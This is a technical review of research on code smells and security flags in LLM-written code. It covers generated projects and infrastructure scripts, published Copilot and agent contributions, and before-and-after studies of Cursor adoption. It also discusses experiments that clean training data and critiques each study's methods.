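Models have more chances to make poor design choices in a whole project than in a single function. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compares student and model projects for a postgraduate assignment to program Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. The student projects date from before and after language models became common. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced 90 projects per prompt, using three prompts that gave different amounts of design advice.

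The models' projects had fewer smells per thousand lines than the students'. But they tended to leave out classes for basic parts of the game, such as a player or a house (one of the small pits), and put unrelated jobs in the same class. These faults apparently added too few detected smells to offset the simpler code. More specific design advice helped the models represent the parts of the game, but it didn't close the gap with the students. On many measures, the later students' projects were more like the models' projects than the earlier students' were, so recent human code may no longer be a baseline free of AI influence.

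### A human baseline for infrastructure code

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 infrastructure scripts written by LLMs and 634 human-written templates from public repositories. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the scripts for 100 tasks, and some models ran in several reasoning modes. Shaw counted the scanners' flags per declared resource, which is something the code sets up, such as a server or a storage area.

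Dividing by the number of resources doesn't fully correct for file size. Human-written files with one resource had 4.51 flags per resource, while those with at least twenty had 1.10. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size. Generated scripts had 4.9 times as many flags per resource as human-written ones when they declared a single resource, 1.8 to 2.4 times as many in the middle groups, and 1.4 times as many in the largest group, where the difference could be due to chance. The overall ratio was 3.5, and the ratio for every model configuration was between 3.2 and 3.9.

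The overall ratio depends heavily on the smallest files, since no other size group has a ratio above 2.4. Resource counts are also least reliable for those files. Shaw acknowledges that the counting program missed resources in some formats, and it found an average of only 0.9 per generated template for Amazon's CloudFormation. If the program counted only one resource in a ten-resource template, that template would fall into the smallest group but have flags from all ten resources. Terraform scripts, which the program counted most reliably, averaged 4.60 flags per resource for models and 2.75 for people, without matching for size. The models still do worse there, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

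A bigger problem is that the first version of the paper described the prompts as asking only for a function, such as a working server. After publication, Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, checked the released files and found that most prompts also specified security settings. One asked for a server with a public address and an "open SSH port", which exposes remote login to the internet. A scanner flags the open port even though the model was following the prompt.

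Shaw confirmed the finding and reclassified the prompts, counting 52 that request something insecure, 33 that request protection and 15 that specify only a function. Chauhan's own rules gave 49, 41 and 10, and the two classifications agree on 75 prompts. The table shows the models' rate as a multiple of the human rate for each kind of prompt.

| What the prompt asks for | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's classification |
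|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| A protective state | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Only a function | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| All prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Requests for insecure code don't explain the whole gap, because every configuration still exceeds the human rate when those prompts are excluded. But the study can no longer show how insecure the models' default choices are. Only the prompts that specify a function could show that, and there are so few of them that reclassifying some changes the ratio from 4.0 to 2.5. Shaw now makes no claim about defaults and recommends a new set of prompts to measure them.

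The human templates were also written for different tasks. Many are teaching examples, which may be unusually careful or may leave out protections to stay short, and Shaw doesn't claim to know which. A fair comparison would require people to write scripts for the same 100 prompts, and they might open the SSH port too.

Microsoft's phi3, the smallest model in the group, had the fewest flags in total because its scripts declared almost no usable resources, but it had the highest rate of flags per resource.

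### Whether the tools treat both kinds of code alike

All these comparisons assume that the analysers make similar mistakes on human and generated code. Paul and colleagues consider this reasonable. Improta and colleagues argue that a rule's false alarms cancel out when the same rule checks every author, unless the rule interacts with an author's style, as the underscore rule does.

Rules that depend on names, such as the keyword rule for hard-coded secrets, are another likely exception. If models choose conventional names such as `db_password` more often than people do, that rule will find more of the hard-coded passwords in generated code and make the code look worse by comparison. Generated code may also look better than it is if a model makes mistakes that few people make, because the developers of these tools mostly wrote their rules for human code.

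Neither study measured precision or recall separately for human and generated code. Improta and colleagues inspected a random selection of flags and found no systematic false positives, but they didn't estimate error rates. Moderate differences in detection accuracy probably wouldn't explain a large gap, such as the sixfold difference in possible command injections in Python, but they might explain a gap of a few percentage points.

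## What studies of published AI-written code found

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers wrote the prompts and scanned all the output. Programmers reject most suggestions, edit some of the others and publish only part of the result. Several teams have scanned this published code and found that analysers flagged 9% to 31% of the files or changes, depending on the analyser and the unit counted. These rates apply to code that somebody accepted, published and labelled as AI-written, and they can differ a lot from the rate for suggestions.

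### How researchers find AI-written code

One way to find published AI-written code is to search GitHub for comments or project descriptions that credit a tool, such as "written by GitHub Copilot". Another is to collect ChatGPT conversations that programmers linked to from GitHub and Hacker News, as the *DevGPT* dataset (2023) does. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) studied the security of code from that dataset, all of it generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chat logs preserve the model's original answer, so researchers can check how much a programmer changed it before publishing.

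Coding agents are easier to trace. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) notes that they often sign commits as co-authors or open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The paper estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents.

All of these methods miss a lot of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which programmers accepted about 22% to 30% of suggestions, and another in which they kept 52% after review. Rejected suggestions leave no trace on GitHub, and most people who accept a suggestion have no reason to mention it.

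Studying only code that credits Copilot can distort the smell rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Copilot makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 300 (30%) are smelly. Programmers accept 250, including 60 smelly ones, and clean up 20 of those before publishing, so 40 of the 250 published pieces (16%) are smelly. They credit Copilot in only 20 of the published pieces. If beginners are more likely to give credit and also leave more smells, 5 of those 20 (25%) might be smelly. A researcher who searches for credits would then find a smell rate of 25%, compared with 30% for all suggestions and 16% for all published pieces.

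Developers who credit an LLM for code seem unusual. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) found that most projects with comments giving this credit are small and little known. Only a minority of the comments include details such as whether a person edited the code, so a smell in a labelled file may come from the model or from a person's edits.

### Code credited to Copilot

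For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and "with CodeWhisperer". Because people also use these phrases in general remarks about the tools, two of the researchers checked about 3,600 results by hand. They kept only code that somebody had credited to a tool, and excluded solutions to simple programming exercises. This left 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them from Copilot. Of the 733, 398 came from projects whose descriptions credited the whole project to the tool, and the other 335 had a comment crediting part of the file to it.

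The researchers scanned each file with CodeQL and a second analyser, Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript. They then checked the flags by hand and discarded false alarms and flags on code that no comment credited to an AI tool. At least one weakness was found in 200 files (27%), including 30% of the Python files and 24% of the JavaScript files. These 200 files had 628 weaknesses of 43 CWE types. The table lists the five most common types.

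| Weakness | CWE | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values that an attacker could predict | 330 | 114 | 18% |
| Code injection (outside input may run as code) | 94 | 62 | 10% |
| Cross-site scripting (outside input may run in a visitor's browser) | 79 | 60 | 10% |
| Command injection (outside input may run as a system command) | 78 | 39 | 6% |
| Uncontrolled search path (the program may load or start the wrong file) | 427 | 35 | 6% |

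Hard-coded passwords and other credentials account for only 22 of the 628, although they dominate the flags in infrastructure scripts. Predictable random numbers were common in games, where they often do no harm. Another 67 cases are ordinary programming mistakes, such as variables without a starting value, function calls with the wrong number of arguments and code that never runs. They have CWE numbers, but most have little to do with security. The 27% is therefore a rate of possible weaknesses, not of files that an attacker could exploit.

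Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched for similar phrases in February 2024 and got 82,413 results, more than half of them text or data files. After filtering, they scanned 7,703 files with CodeQL and found weaknesses with a CWE number in 12%. The share in Python was higher, at 16% to 19%, but still below the 30% that Fu and colleagues found.

The code in the larger sample wasn't necessarily safer. Schreiber and Tippe used one analyser instead of two, and they assumed that the AI-written part of a file began at the comment crediting the tool, a looser test than checking each flagged issue against the comments around it. ChatGPT also wrote about 92% of their files, whereas Copilot wrote about 92% of the smaller sample.

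Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search for Python files to collect Copilot-written code, which they later asked Copilot Chat to repair. They found 171 files that Copilot had apparently written in full and 140 that it had written in part. Pysmell, a detector for ten types of Python smell, raised 57 flags in the first group and 630 in the second. The researchers could trace only 45 of the 630 to Copilot, so they excluded the other 585. That left 102 smells in 46 of the 311 files (15%).

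Counting every smell in these files would have given a total almost seven times as high. Copilot may have produced some of the other 585 smells, though, because a programmer could have credited it for one function and not for the next. The mixed files also can't show whether people or Copilot wrote smellier code, since the published counts don't include how many lines each wrote.

The most common of the 102 smells was a deeply nested container, such as a list of lists of lists, with 41 cases. Another 22 were functions with too many parameters, and 14 were overly long functions. Pysmell covers only structural smells like these and has no rules for indentation, naming or security, which is one reason the 15% is so much lower than most of the Pylint results for Copilot's suggestions.

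### How well Copilot repaired published code

Both teams asked Copilot Chat to remove the problems they had found. In the study of code smells, naming the smell in the prompt helped most with long parameter lists. Copilot Chat removed 21 of 22 with the name in the prompt and none without it. It left 11 of 36 deeply nested containers in place even when the prompt named them.

Fu and colleagues selected 90 files with 295 weaknesses. They first used Copilot's built-in "/fix" command, then asked Copilot whether the code had a security weakness, and finally gave it the analysers' warnings. The table shows how many weaknesses disappeared.

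| Weakness | Cases | "/fix" | Question about security | Warnings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random values | 55 | 5 | 13 | 54 |
| Code injection | 42 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| Command injection | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-coded password | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All 295 weaknesses | 295 | 57 (19%) | 94 (32%) | 163 (55%) |

The overall repair rate of 55% depends heavily on the mix of weaknesses. A third of the successful repairs replaced predictable random numbers, which usually takes one standard change. Copilot Chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, removed none of the command injections and few of the code injections, which can be far more dangerous. Repairing those requires deciding which inputs the program should accept, and an analyser's warning doesn't contain that information. The researchers used the same analysers to check the repairs,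 so a weakness counted as fixed if they no longer flagged it.

### Pull requests and commits from agents

Most recent studies of agents use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests and identifies agents by their accounts, the labels their platforms add and the records attached to commits. Researchers mostly work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex agent, a newer product than the 2021 model of the same name, opened 65% of these. Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code opened the rest.

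Scanning a project with an analyser before and after a change separates new flags from old ones. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, did this for merged bug fixes. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, looked at pull requests that received no comments, including rejected ones. Liu and colleagues built their own dataset of commits that carry the name of one of five AI assistants.

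| Study | What the researchers scanned | Analysers | Share that added flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | 1,210 merged bug fixes in Python | SonarQube | 16% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 Python pull requests without comments | Pylint | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | Pylint, ESLint, Semgrep | 9% |

Part of the spread comes from the difference in units. A pull request often contains several commits, so it has more chances to add a flag. Hasan and colleagues also counted only net increases, while the other two teams counted any change that added a flag, even if it removed others.

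In both studies that broke the flags down by type, about 89% were for code smells. The most common smells in the bug fixes were repeated pieces of text, hard-to-follow functions and unused parameters. In the larger set of commits, the most common was code that catches every error without distinguishing between them, which can hide a failure. Security flags were rarer, appearing in 1.7% of the commits, and 98.5% of the uncommented pull requests left the number of security flags unchanged.

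A few changes can skew these totals. One Cursor pull request added 233 of the 1,190 flags that Cynthia and colleagues found, raising Cursor's average from about 2.5 flags per pull request to 8.3. When the researchers counted flags per changed line, the differences between agents were small enough to be due to chance.

Two narrower AIDev studies found similar patterns. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files, which contain instructions for assembling a program. Agents added smells to 66 and removed them from 31, while 824 had none before or after. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests from a set of more than 33,000. Even these introduced weaknesses, including injection flaws and unsafe file paths.

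### What happens to rejected and merged code

Hasan and colleagues examined rejected pull requests, which such samples usually leave out, by merging each one into a private copy of the project. Among Codex's pull requests, 47% of the rejected ones increased the number of Pylint flags, compared with 30% of the accepted ones. The researchers conclude that smells don't explain the maintainers' decisions, partly because Claude's pull requests showed the opposite pattern. But the four agents other than Codex contributed only 205 pull requests between them, and with roughly 200 Codex rejections, the gap for Codex is too large to dismiss easily as chance. Rejected pull requests may have been longer, which could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a sample of only merged code would understate how often Codex's proposals added smells.

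Another of Hasan and colleagues' results is probably an artefact. They report that about 93% of Codex's accepted pull requests introduced duplicated code and about 93% removed it. They call the match a coincidence, but a more likely explanation is that Pylint's message includes the line numbers of the duplicated code. If an edit moves those lines, a new message replaces the old one even though the duplication hasn't changed. This doesn't affect the net changes in the table.

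Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 flags after the commits that introduced them and found that 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The other 77% include both repairs and flags that disappeared because somebody deleted or rewrote the file. The researchers searched every branch of each project, including experimental versions, so some of the commits may never have reached the main version. More than half of the flags were less than three months old.

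In one study, AI commits removed slightly more flagged code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). However, a new flag counted only if it was on a line the commit had changed, while a removed flag counted anywhere in the file. This method favours removals, and the totals differ by less than 2%, so they are weak evidence that AI assistants remove more code smells than they add. The commits added about 1.5 times as many security flags as they removed, despite the same bias.

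Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues include a human baseline. Liu and colleagues say they could not build a reliable one because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. Their 9% figure therefore doesn't show whether assistants add smells more often than people do.

### Agents that don't announce themselves

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, counted some of the agent-written pull requests that labels miss. They collected 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code from January 2025 to May 2026. An agent had openly submitted or signed 10,779 of them. Another 27,842 looked like the work of a person or an ordinary bot, but their commits contained an agent's signature. Undisclosed agent pull requests outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1, not counting those that left no trace.

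Disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34% of their pull requests, compared with about 20% for undisclosed agents and 21% for people. This difference affects smell counts because most smells appear in new infrastructure. In a matched sample, about 40% of pull requests that created infrastructure added a smell, whether an agent or a person wrote them, compared with 1% to 3% of those that adjusted existing settings. Barrak and colleagues say AIDev consists mainly of disclosed pull requests. Such a dataset could make agents look worse simply because it contains more new infrastructure.

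Maintainers merged 87% of Copilot's pull requests when a programmer submitted the agent's work, but 70% when the agent submitted it. The programmer may have checked the code first or had more standing in the project.

To compare agents with people more fairly, the researchers paired each agent's pull request with a human one from the same project and period. They looked for six smells that can waste resources or make a system hard to manage, such as oversized servers and logs that nobody deletes. In 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones added such a smell.

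| Pairs | Agent pull requests that added a smell | Human pull requests that added a smell |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed agents (2,294) | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Disclosed agents (351) | 15.1% | 13.1% |
| All (2,645) | 10.4% | 10.3% |

Disclosed agents had a higher rate than undisclosed ones, but people working on the same projects did too, so much of the difference probably comes from the projects. The result covers only these six smells, which don't include passwords or open ports. Some of the "human" pull requests may also contain AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

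About a third of the pull requests that seem to come from people are from simple bots that update software versions. These updates rarely add smells, so a comparison that includes them would make people's code look cleaner than it is.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of labelling individual lines by measuring whole projects. It covered 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and ran SonarQube on monthly versions of the code from January 2024 to August 2025.

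Most active projects grow and collect more warnings even without Cursor. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a project has 200 warnings before adopting Cursor and 300 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 200 to 240. The adopter would probably have reached 240 too, so the estimated effect is 60 warnings, or 25% more than expected.

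For comparison, the researchers chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had similar past activity. Projects that adopted Cursor late also served as comparisons until they adopted it. A statistical model then predicted how many warnings each adopter would have had without Cursor, taking into account the project's usual number of warnings, the month, the project's size and its number of contributors.

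Adoption raised warnings by 30% and cognitive complexity, SonarQube's measure of how hard code is to follow, by 42%. (The 42% is from the paper's results table; its discussion gives 25%.) Both increases lasted. Programmers also added code much faster in the first two months, but that gain then largely vanished.

The method assumes that adopters and the comparison projects would have developed alike without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which supports this assumption. The effects were also stronger where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits, as expected if Cursor caused them. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large and complicated, and a project's past activity can't reveal such plans. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools as well, so the estimates show the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary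 practice, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

More warnings also don't necessarily mean worse code per line. In a second model, which accounted for the previous month's figures and project size, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. They conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from writing more code. Both models adjust for size in some way, but the result for warnings depends more on the choice of model than the result for complexity does.

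Two later studies used the same approach for coding agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) grouped projects by whether they had used AI tools before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grouped them by how much written configuration for AI tools they stored with their code.

| Projects | Warnings | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents, no earlier AI tool | +18% | +35% |
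| Adopted agents, earlier AI tool | +19% (could be chance) | +43% |
| Adopted agents, less AI configuration | +24% | +53% |
| Adopted agents, more AI configuration | +14% | +27% |

Complexity rose in every group, including projects with earlier AI tools, which did not get measurably faster with agents. The smaller increases in projects with more configuration may mean that written instructions help, but teams that write them may also review code more carefully. The difference in warnings is less certain than the one in complexity, because warnings in the projects with less configuration were already somewhat elevated before they adopted agents.

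## Whether smells pass from training data to output

Training data contains smells, and so does the code that models write. Models may learn them from their data, since training makes common patterns more probable, but the smells could also have other causes. Some rules, such as Pylint's limit on line length, flag a lot of Python whoever wrote it, and a model can make mistakes that are rare in its data. Earlier studies only compared the smells in the data with the smells in the output. Two teams have since run the most direct test, changing the training data and keeping everything else the same. In both cases, cleaning the data removed most of the flags from the output.

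### Comparing lists of smells

Siddiq and colleagues tested GPT-Code-Clippy, the open-source imitation of Copilot whose three training datasets they had scanned. Its developers had fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on different mixtures of code. Siddiq and colleagues compared the base model with nine fine-tuned versions. Each version wrote ten answers to each of the 164 HumanEval exercises, or 1,640 in all.

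Every type of smell in the output of the version fine-tuned only on APPS also occurred in APPS. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign that smells leak from the training data into the output.

The result would be likely even if fine-tuning on APPS had no effect on smells. APPS has 520,154 Pylint flags, so it probably contains every common type, while the model's output has only 976 flags. There is even less evidence on security smells, because Bandit flagged the output only twice. APPS contains 15 types of security smell. If these types accounted for 95% of the security flags in Python code of any origin, two flags picked at random from such code would both match a type in APPS 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Larger datasets contain more types, so any output is more likely to match them.

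Pylint flagged five smells in the output of all ten versions of the model, including the base model: undefined variables, overlong lines, unused arguments, statements with no effect and stray pieces of text. All five are also among the most common smells in the fine-tuning datasets. The model therefore produced these smells before it was fine-tuned on those datasets, although its original training data included code from GitHub.

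Smells appeared in 18% of the base model's answers and in 69% after fine-tuning on the Python part of CodeSearchNet. This increase is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because most of the base model's answers were not valid Python and Bandit could not parse them. The table shows the smelly answers as a share of those Bandit could parse, assuming Pylint failed on the same ones.

| Fine-tuned on | Readable answers | Smelly answers | Share of all answers | Share of readable answers |
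|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 326 | 292 | 18% | 90% |
| APPS | 299 | 274 | 17% | 92% |
| Code Clippy | 473 | 469 | 29% | 99% |
| CodeSearchNet, all languages | 1,376 | 1,102 | 67% | 80% |
| CodeSearchNet, Python only | 1,380 | 1,132 | 69% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on CodeSearchNet apparently taught the model to write valid Python, which gave Pylint more code to flag. Among the answers that Pylint could read, smells were slightly less common than in the base model's output. Two versions fine-tuned on both Code Clippy and CodeSearchNet don't fit this pattern. Only 16% of their readable answers contained smells, and the study doesn't explain why.

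Two later comparisons have similar limits. Paul and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the types of smell in models' Java code and those in the human-written reference solutions. But a few very common types, such as bad indentation, can produce a correlation that high, and the reference solutions were not the models' training data. Xue and colleagues had three models write 1,000 Python functions each. Naming problems made up 66% to 76% of SonarQube's flags on the generated functions, close to the 66% in CodeSearchNet. Commented-out code made up 5% of the flags in CodeSearchNet, but the results for the generated functions list none.

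### Retraining a model on cleaned data

Improta and colleagues ran the direct test. They started with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack that they had scanned with Semgrep. The experiment had five steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model on all of these functions, each paired with its description and first line.
2. They gave the model the descriptions and first lines of 551,641 other functions, had it write the code, and scanned the results with Semgrep.
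3. They deleted the roughly 257,000 functions that Semgrep had flagged or that contained syntax errors from the training data. This left 4,156,154 functions.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the cleaned data.
5. They had this second model write the same 551,641 functions and scanned those too.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all data | Fine-tuned on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
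| Functions with a flag | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total flags | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| HumanEval exercises solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Functions identical to the human version | 3% | 11% | 11% |

Deleting about 6% of the training data cut the share of flagged functions by 63%. The model trained on the cleaned data solved about as many HumanEval exercises as the model trained on the full data. The difference of one percentage point could easily be chance, though HumanEval has only 164 exercises, too few to detect small losses.

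The paper also reports an odds ratio of 6.37, which it describes as six times higher odds of getting a flagged function from the model trained on all the data. With flag rates of 5.85% and 2.16%, the odds are about 2.8 times higher. The 6.37 comes from a test that compares the two models' answers to each prompt and normally counts only the prompts where just one answer is flagged. If that is the case here, cleaning the training data removed the flag on about 24,100 prompts, introduced one on 3,800, and left 8,100 flagged with both models.

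Semgrep still flagged about 2% of the cleaned model's functions, even though it had flagged nothing in the model's fine-tuning data. Some of the flagged patterns may come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training data, which nobody cleaned for this experiment. Others may be the model's own mistakes.

### Security flags fell less

The total number of flags fell by 69%, but the fall varied by category. Improta and colleagues give the total for each model and each category's share of it. For security, this works out as:

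73,251 × 6.87% ≈ 5,032 flags with all data

22,466 × 12.29% ≈ 2,761 flags with cleaned data

1 − 2,761 ÷ 5,032 ≈ 45%

The same calculation gives the other categories.

| Category | Before fine-tuning | All data | Cleaned data | Change after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
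| Correctness | 1,100 | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |
| All flags | 62,700 | 73,300 | 22,500 | −69% |

For readers mainly interested in security, 45% is the more relevant figure. Security flags were about as common before fine-tuning as after fine-tuning on all the data, so the model probably learned many of these patterns in its original training. The task may also cause some flags, because the simplest way to write a function that runs a system command or loads stored objects may trigger a security rule regardless of the training data.

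In one example, the prompt was for a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, which Semgrep flags as outdated, and the model trained on cleaned data used SHA-256, a modern alternative. Cleaning should produce this kind of change, but it may not have made anyone safer here, because a listing number is usually public and the hash may just serve as a label.

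### When the same tool cleans and scores

Semgrep both flagged the functions to delete and scored the model's output, which can make cleaning look more effective than it is. Suppose there are two ways to call an outdated hash function, and Semgrep detects only the first. Before cleaning, the model's code contains 80 calls of the first kind and 20 of the second. Cleaning deletes only the first kind from the training data. The retrained model writes 10 calls of the first kind and 40 of the second, and uses a modern hash function in the other 50 cases. Semgrep would report a fall of 88%, from 80 to 10, but the total number of outdated calls fell by 50%, from 100 to 50.

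This is a good objection to the size of the improvement, but not to the link between training data and output. Both models started from the same copy of DeepSeek-Coder and answered the same prompts. When the fine-tuning data no longer contained patterns that Semgrep recognises, those patterns became much rarer in the output, which is strong evidence that the model had learned at least some of them from the data.

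Researchers could measure how much the code improved by scoring it with a different analyser, or by asking reviewers to rate it without telling them which model wrote each function. Neither would require retraining the models if the data that Improta and colleagues published includes the generated functions.

Improta and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much the flag rate varies between training runs. They didn't train a version on data with 257,000 randomly chosen functions removed, which would show whether it matters which functions are missing or only how many. It is hard to see, though, why randomly removing 6% of the data would cut flagged functions by 63%.

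### Common in the output, rare in the data

The model did not simply reproduce the mixture of smells in its data. Maintainability problems made up about 20% of the issues in the training data but 65% of those in the output of the model trained on all of it. Per function, they were roughly six times as common in the output. Improta and colleagues attribute this mainly to two patterns that are rare in the training data. One is a method call without its parentheses, and the other is an `if` statement whose two branches are identical, as in this invented example:

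```
if user.is_active:
    return user.name
else:
    return user.name
```

Few programmers would write an `else` branch that repeats the lines above it, but a small model that predicts one token at a time might, because repeating those lines can be the most probable continuation after `else:`.

But maintainability flags also fell by 71% after cleaning. A model may need only a few examples to learn a pattern that it then overuses. This explanation is uncertain because the published totals don't show whether both patterns became rarer.

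Some of the fall may not be an improvement. The rule for missing parentheses also flags some correct lines, such as `return self.is_ready`, so cleaning also deleted functions containing those lines. A model that learns to avoid these lines will get fewer flags without writing better code. HumanEval is unlikely to reveal any harm from this, because its exercises are mostly standalone functions rather than parts of classes.

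### Rewriting the smells

Deleting a flagged function also discards anything useful in it. Xue and colleagues kept the functions and rewrote the smelly parts. Their tool, SmellCC, passes each flag that SonarQube raises on CodeSearchNet to a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The prompt contains the location of the smell, step-by-step instructions for fixing that type and a short example. To merge two nested `if` statements, for instance, the model has to identify what each condition does, determine how they relate, and then write them as one.

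SmellCC reduced the number of flags by 92%, from 203,180 to 17,075. It did worst on long parameter lists, removing 58% of them, because shortening a list usually requires changing every call to the function.

Rewriting can also break code. Xue and colleagues ran SmellCC on 50 projects with working tests, and the fixes for 91.3% of the 15,994 smells they processed passed the check that the code still behaved as before. If the 8.7% failure rate is typical, about 16,000 of the changes to the whole dataset may have broken something. Many of these would do little harm in training data. In one case SmellCC renamed a function from `Eq` to `equality`, which would break any code that still calls `Eq`, but a function that stands alone in a dataset has no callers.

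Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the original data and on the cleaned data. Each model wrote functions for 1,000 descriptions that were not in the training data, and SonarQube counted the flags.

| Model | Flags before fine-tuning | Original data | Cleaned data | Fall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) | 152 | 159 | 62 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 137 | 167 | 34 | 80% |
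| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 126 | 154 | 26 | 83% |

The abstract gives only the 80% and 83% figures. Fine-tuning on the original data increased the number of flags in all three models, though by only seven in the first. This is further evidence that smells in training data lead to more smells in output.

Fewer naming flags account for much of the improvement. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, naming flags fell from 124 to 16, while all other flags fell from 43 to 18, or 58%. Excluding naming flags, the count fell 69% for the older DeepSeek-Coder and 80% for Qwen. Some of the naming changes would make little difference to a reader, since the naming rule checks only a name's form.

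This experiment is circular in the same way as the previous one, because SonarQube was used both to identify the code for SmellCC to change and to score the models. It also changed two things at once, since the cleaned data has fewer smells and contains many functions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrote. A model trained on those functions may learn other patterns from DeepSeek-Coder-V2's code. To separate the two effects, researchers could use DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to rewrite the same functions without removing the smells, then train another version of the model on the result.

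Xue and colleagues also hid one line in each of 1,000 functions, had the models fill it in, and ran the projects' own tests. This result doesn't depend on SonarQube's scoring.

| Model | Passed before fine-tuning | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 73.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 81.6% | 78.7% | 88.3% |

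All three models got worse after training on the original data and better after training on the cleaned data. This suggests that the rewritten code was more useful for training in a way that SonarQube's rules don't define. The result can't show that removing the smells caused the improvement, since the rewriting could have improved the functions in other ways.

### Measuring a model's tendency to write a smell

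Counting flags requires generating a lot of code. Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, proposed a measure that works on existing code. Their Propensity Smelly Score (PSC) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a known smell. If the smell runs from token *i* to token *j*, the score is

PSC = (*p*ᵢ + … + *p*ⱼ) ÷ (*j* − *i* + 1)

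Each *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual token, given all the tokens before it, and the score is the average of these probabilities. Velasco and colleagues treat a score of at least 0.5 as a sign that the model tends to produce the smell.

Pylint flags the line `except Exception:` as overly broad error handling. The table splits the line into three tokens and shows two invented models.

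| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| `except` | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| `Exception` | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| `:` | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PSC (average) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Probability of writing all three (product) | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Model B would almost always name a more specific error, which is the better practice, and would write the flagged line only about 2% of the time. Its score is still above 0.5 because the score averages token probabilities, and the tokens around the important one are easy to predict. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a smell is more likely than not, although Velasco and colleagues describe the threshold that way.

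The score was applied to CodeLlama and Mistral, two open models with seven billion parameters each, using 100 examples of each of 13 Pylint smells from popular GitHub projects. Ten of the 13 smells scored above 0.5 for both models. Overly broad error handling scored 0.80 and 0.77, while functions with too many arguments scored 0.40 and 0.36. Part of this difference may reflect how predictable the tokens are. A model can easily guess the word `Exception` but has little chance of guessing the names a programmer chose for seven arguments. Comparing each smell with a clean version of the same code would help correct for this.

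Velasco and colleagues suggest that the high scores result from public training code, which often has smells, but say a separate study is needed to confirm this. They also note that the score is measured on code that already contains the smell, so it may not match what a model writes freely.

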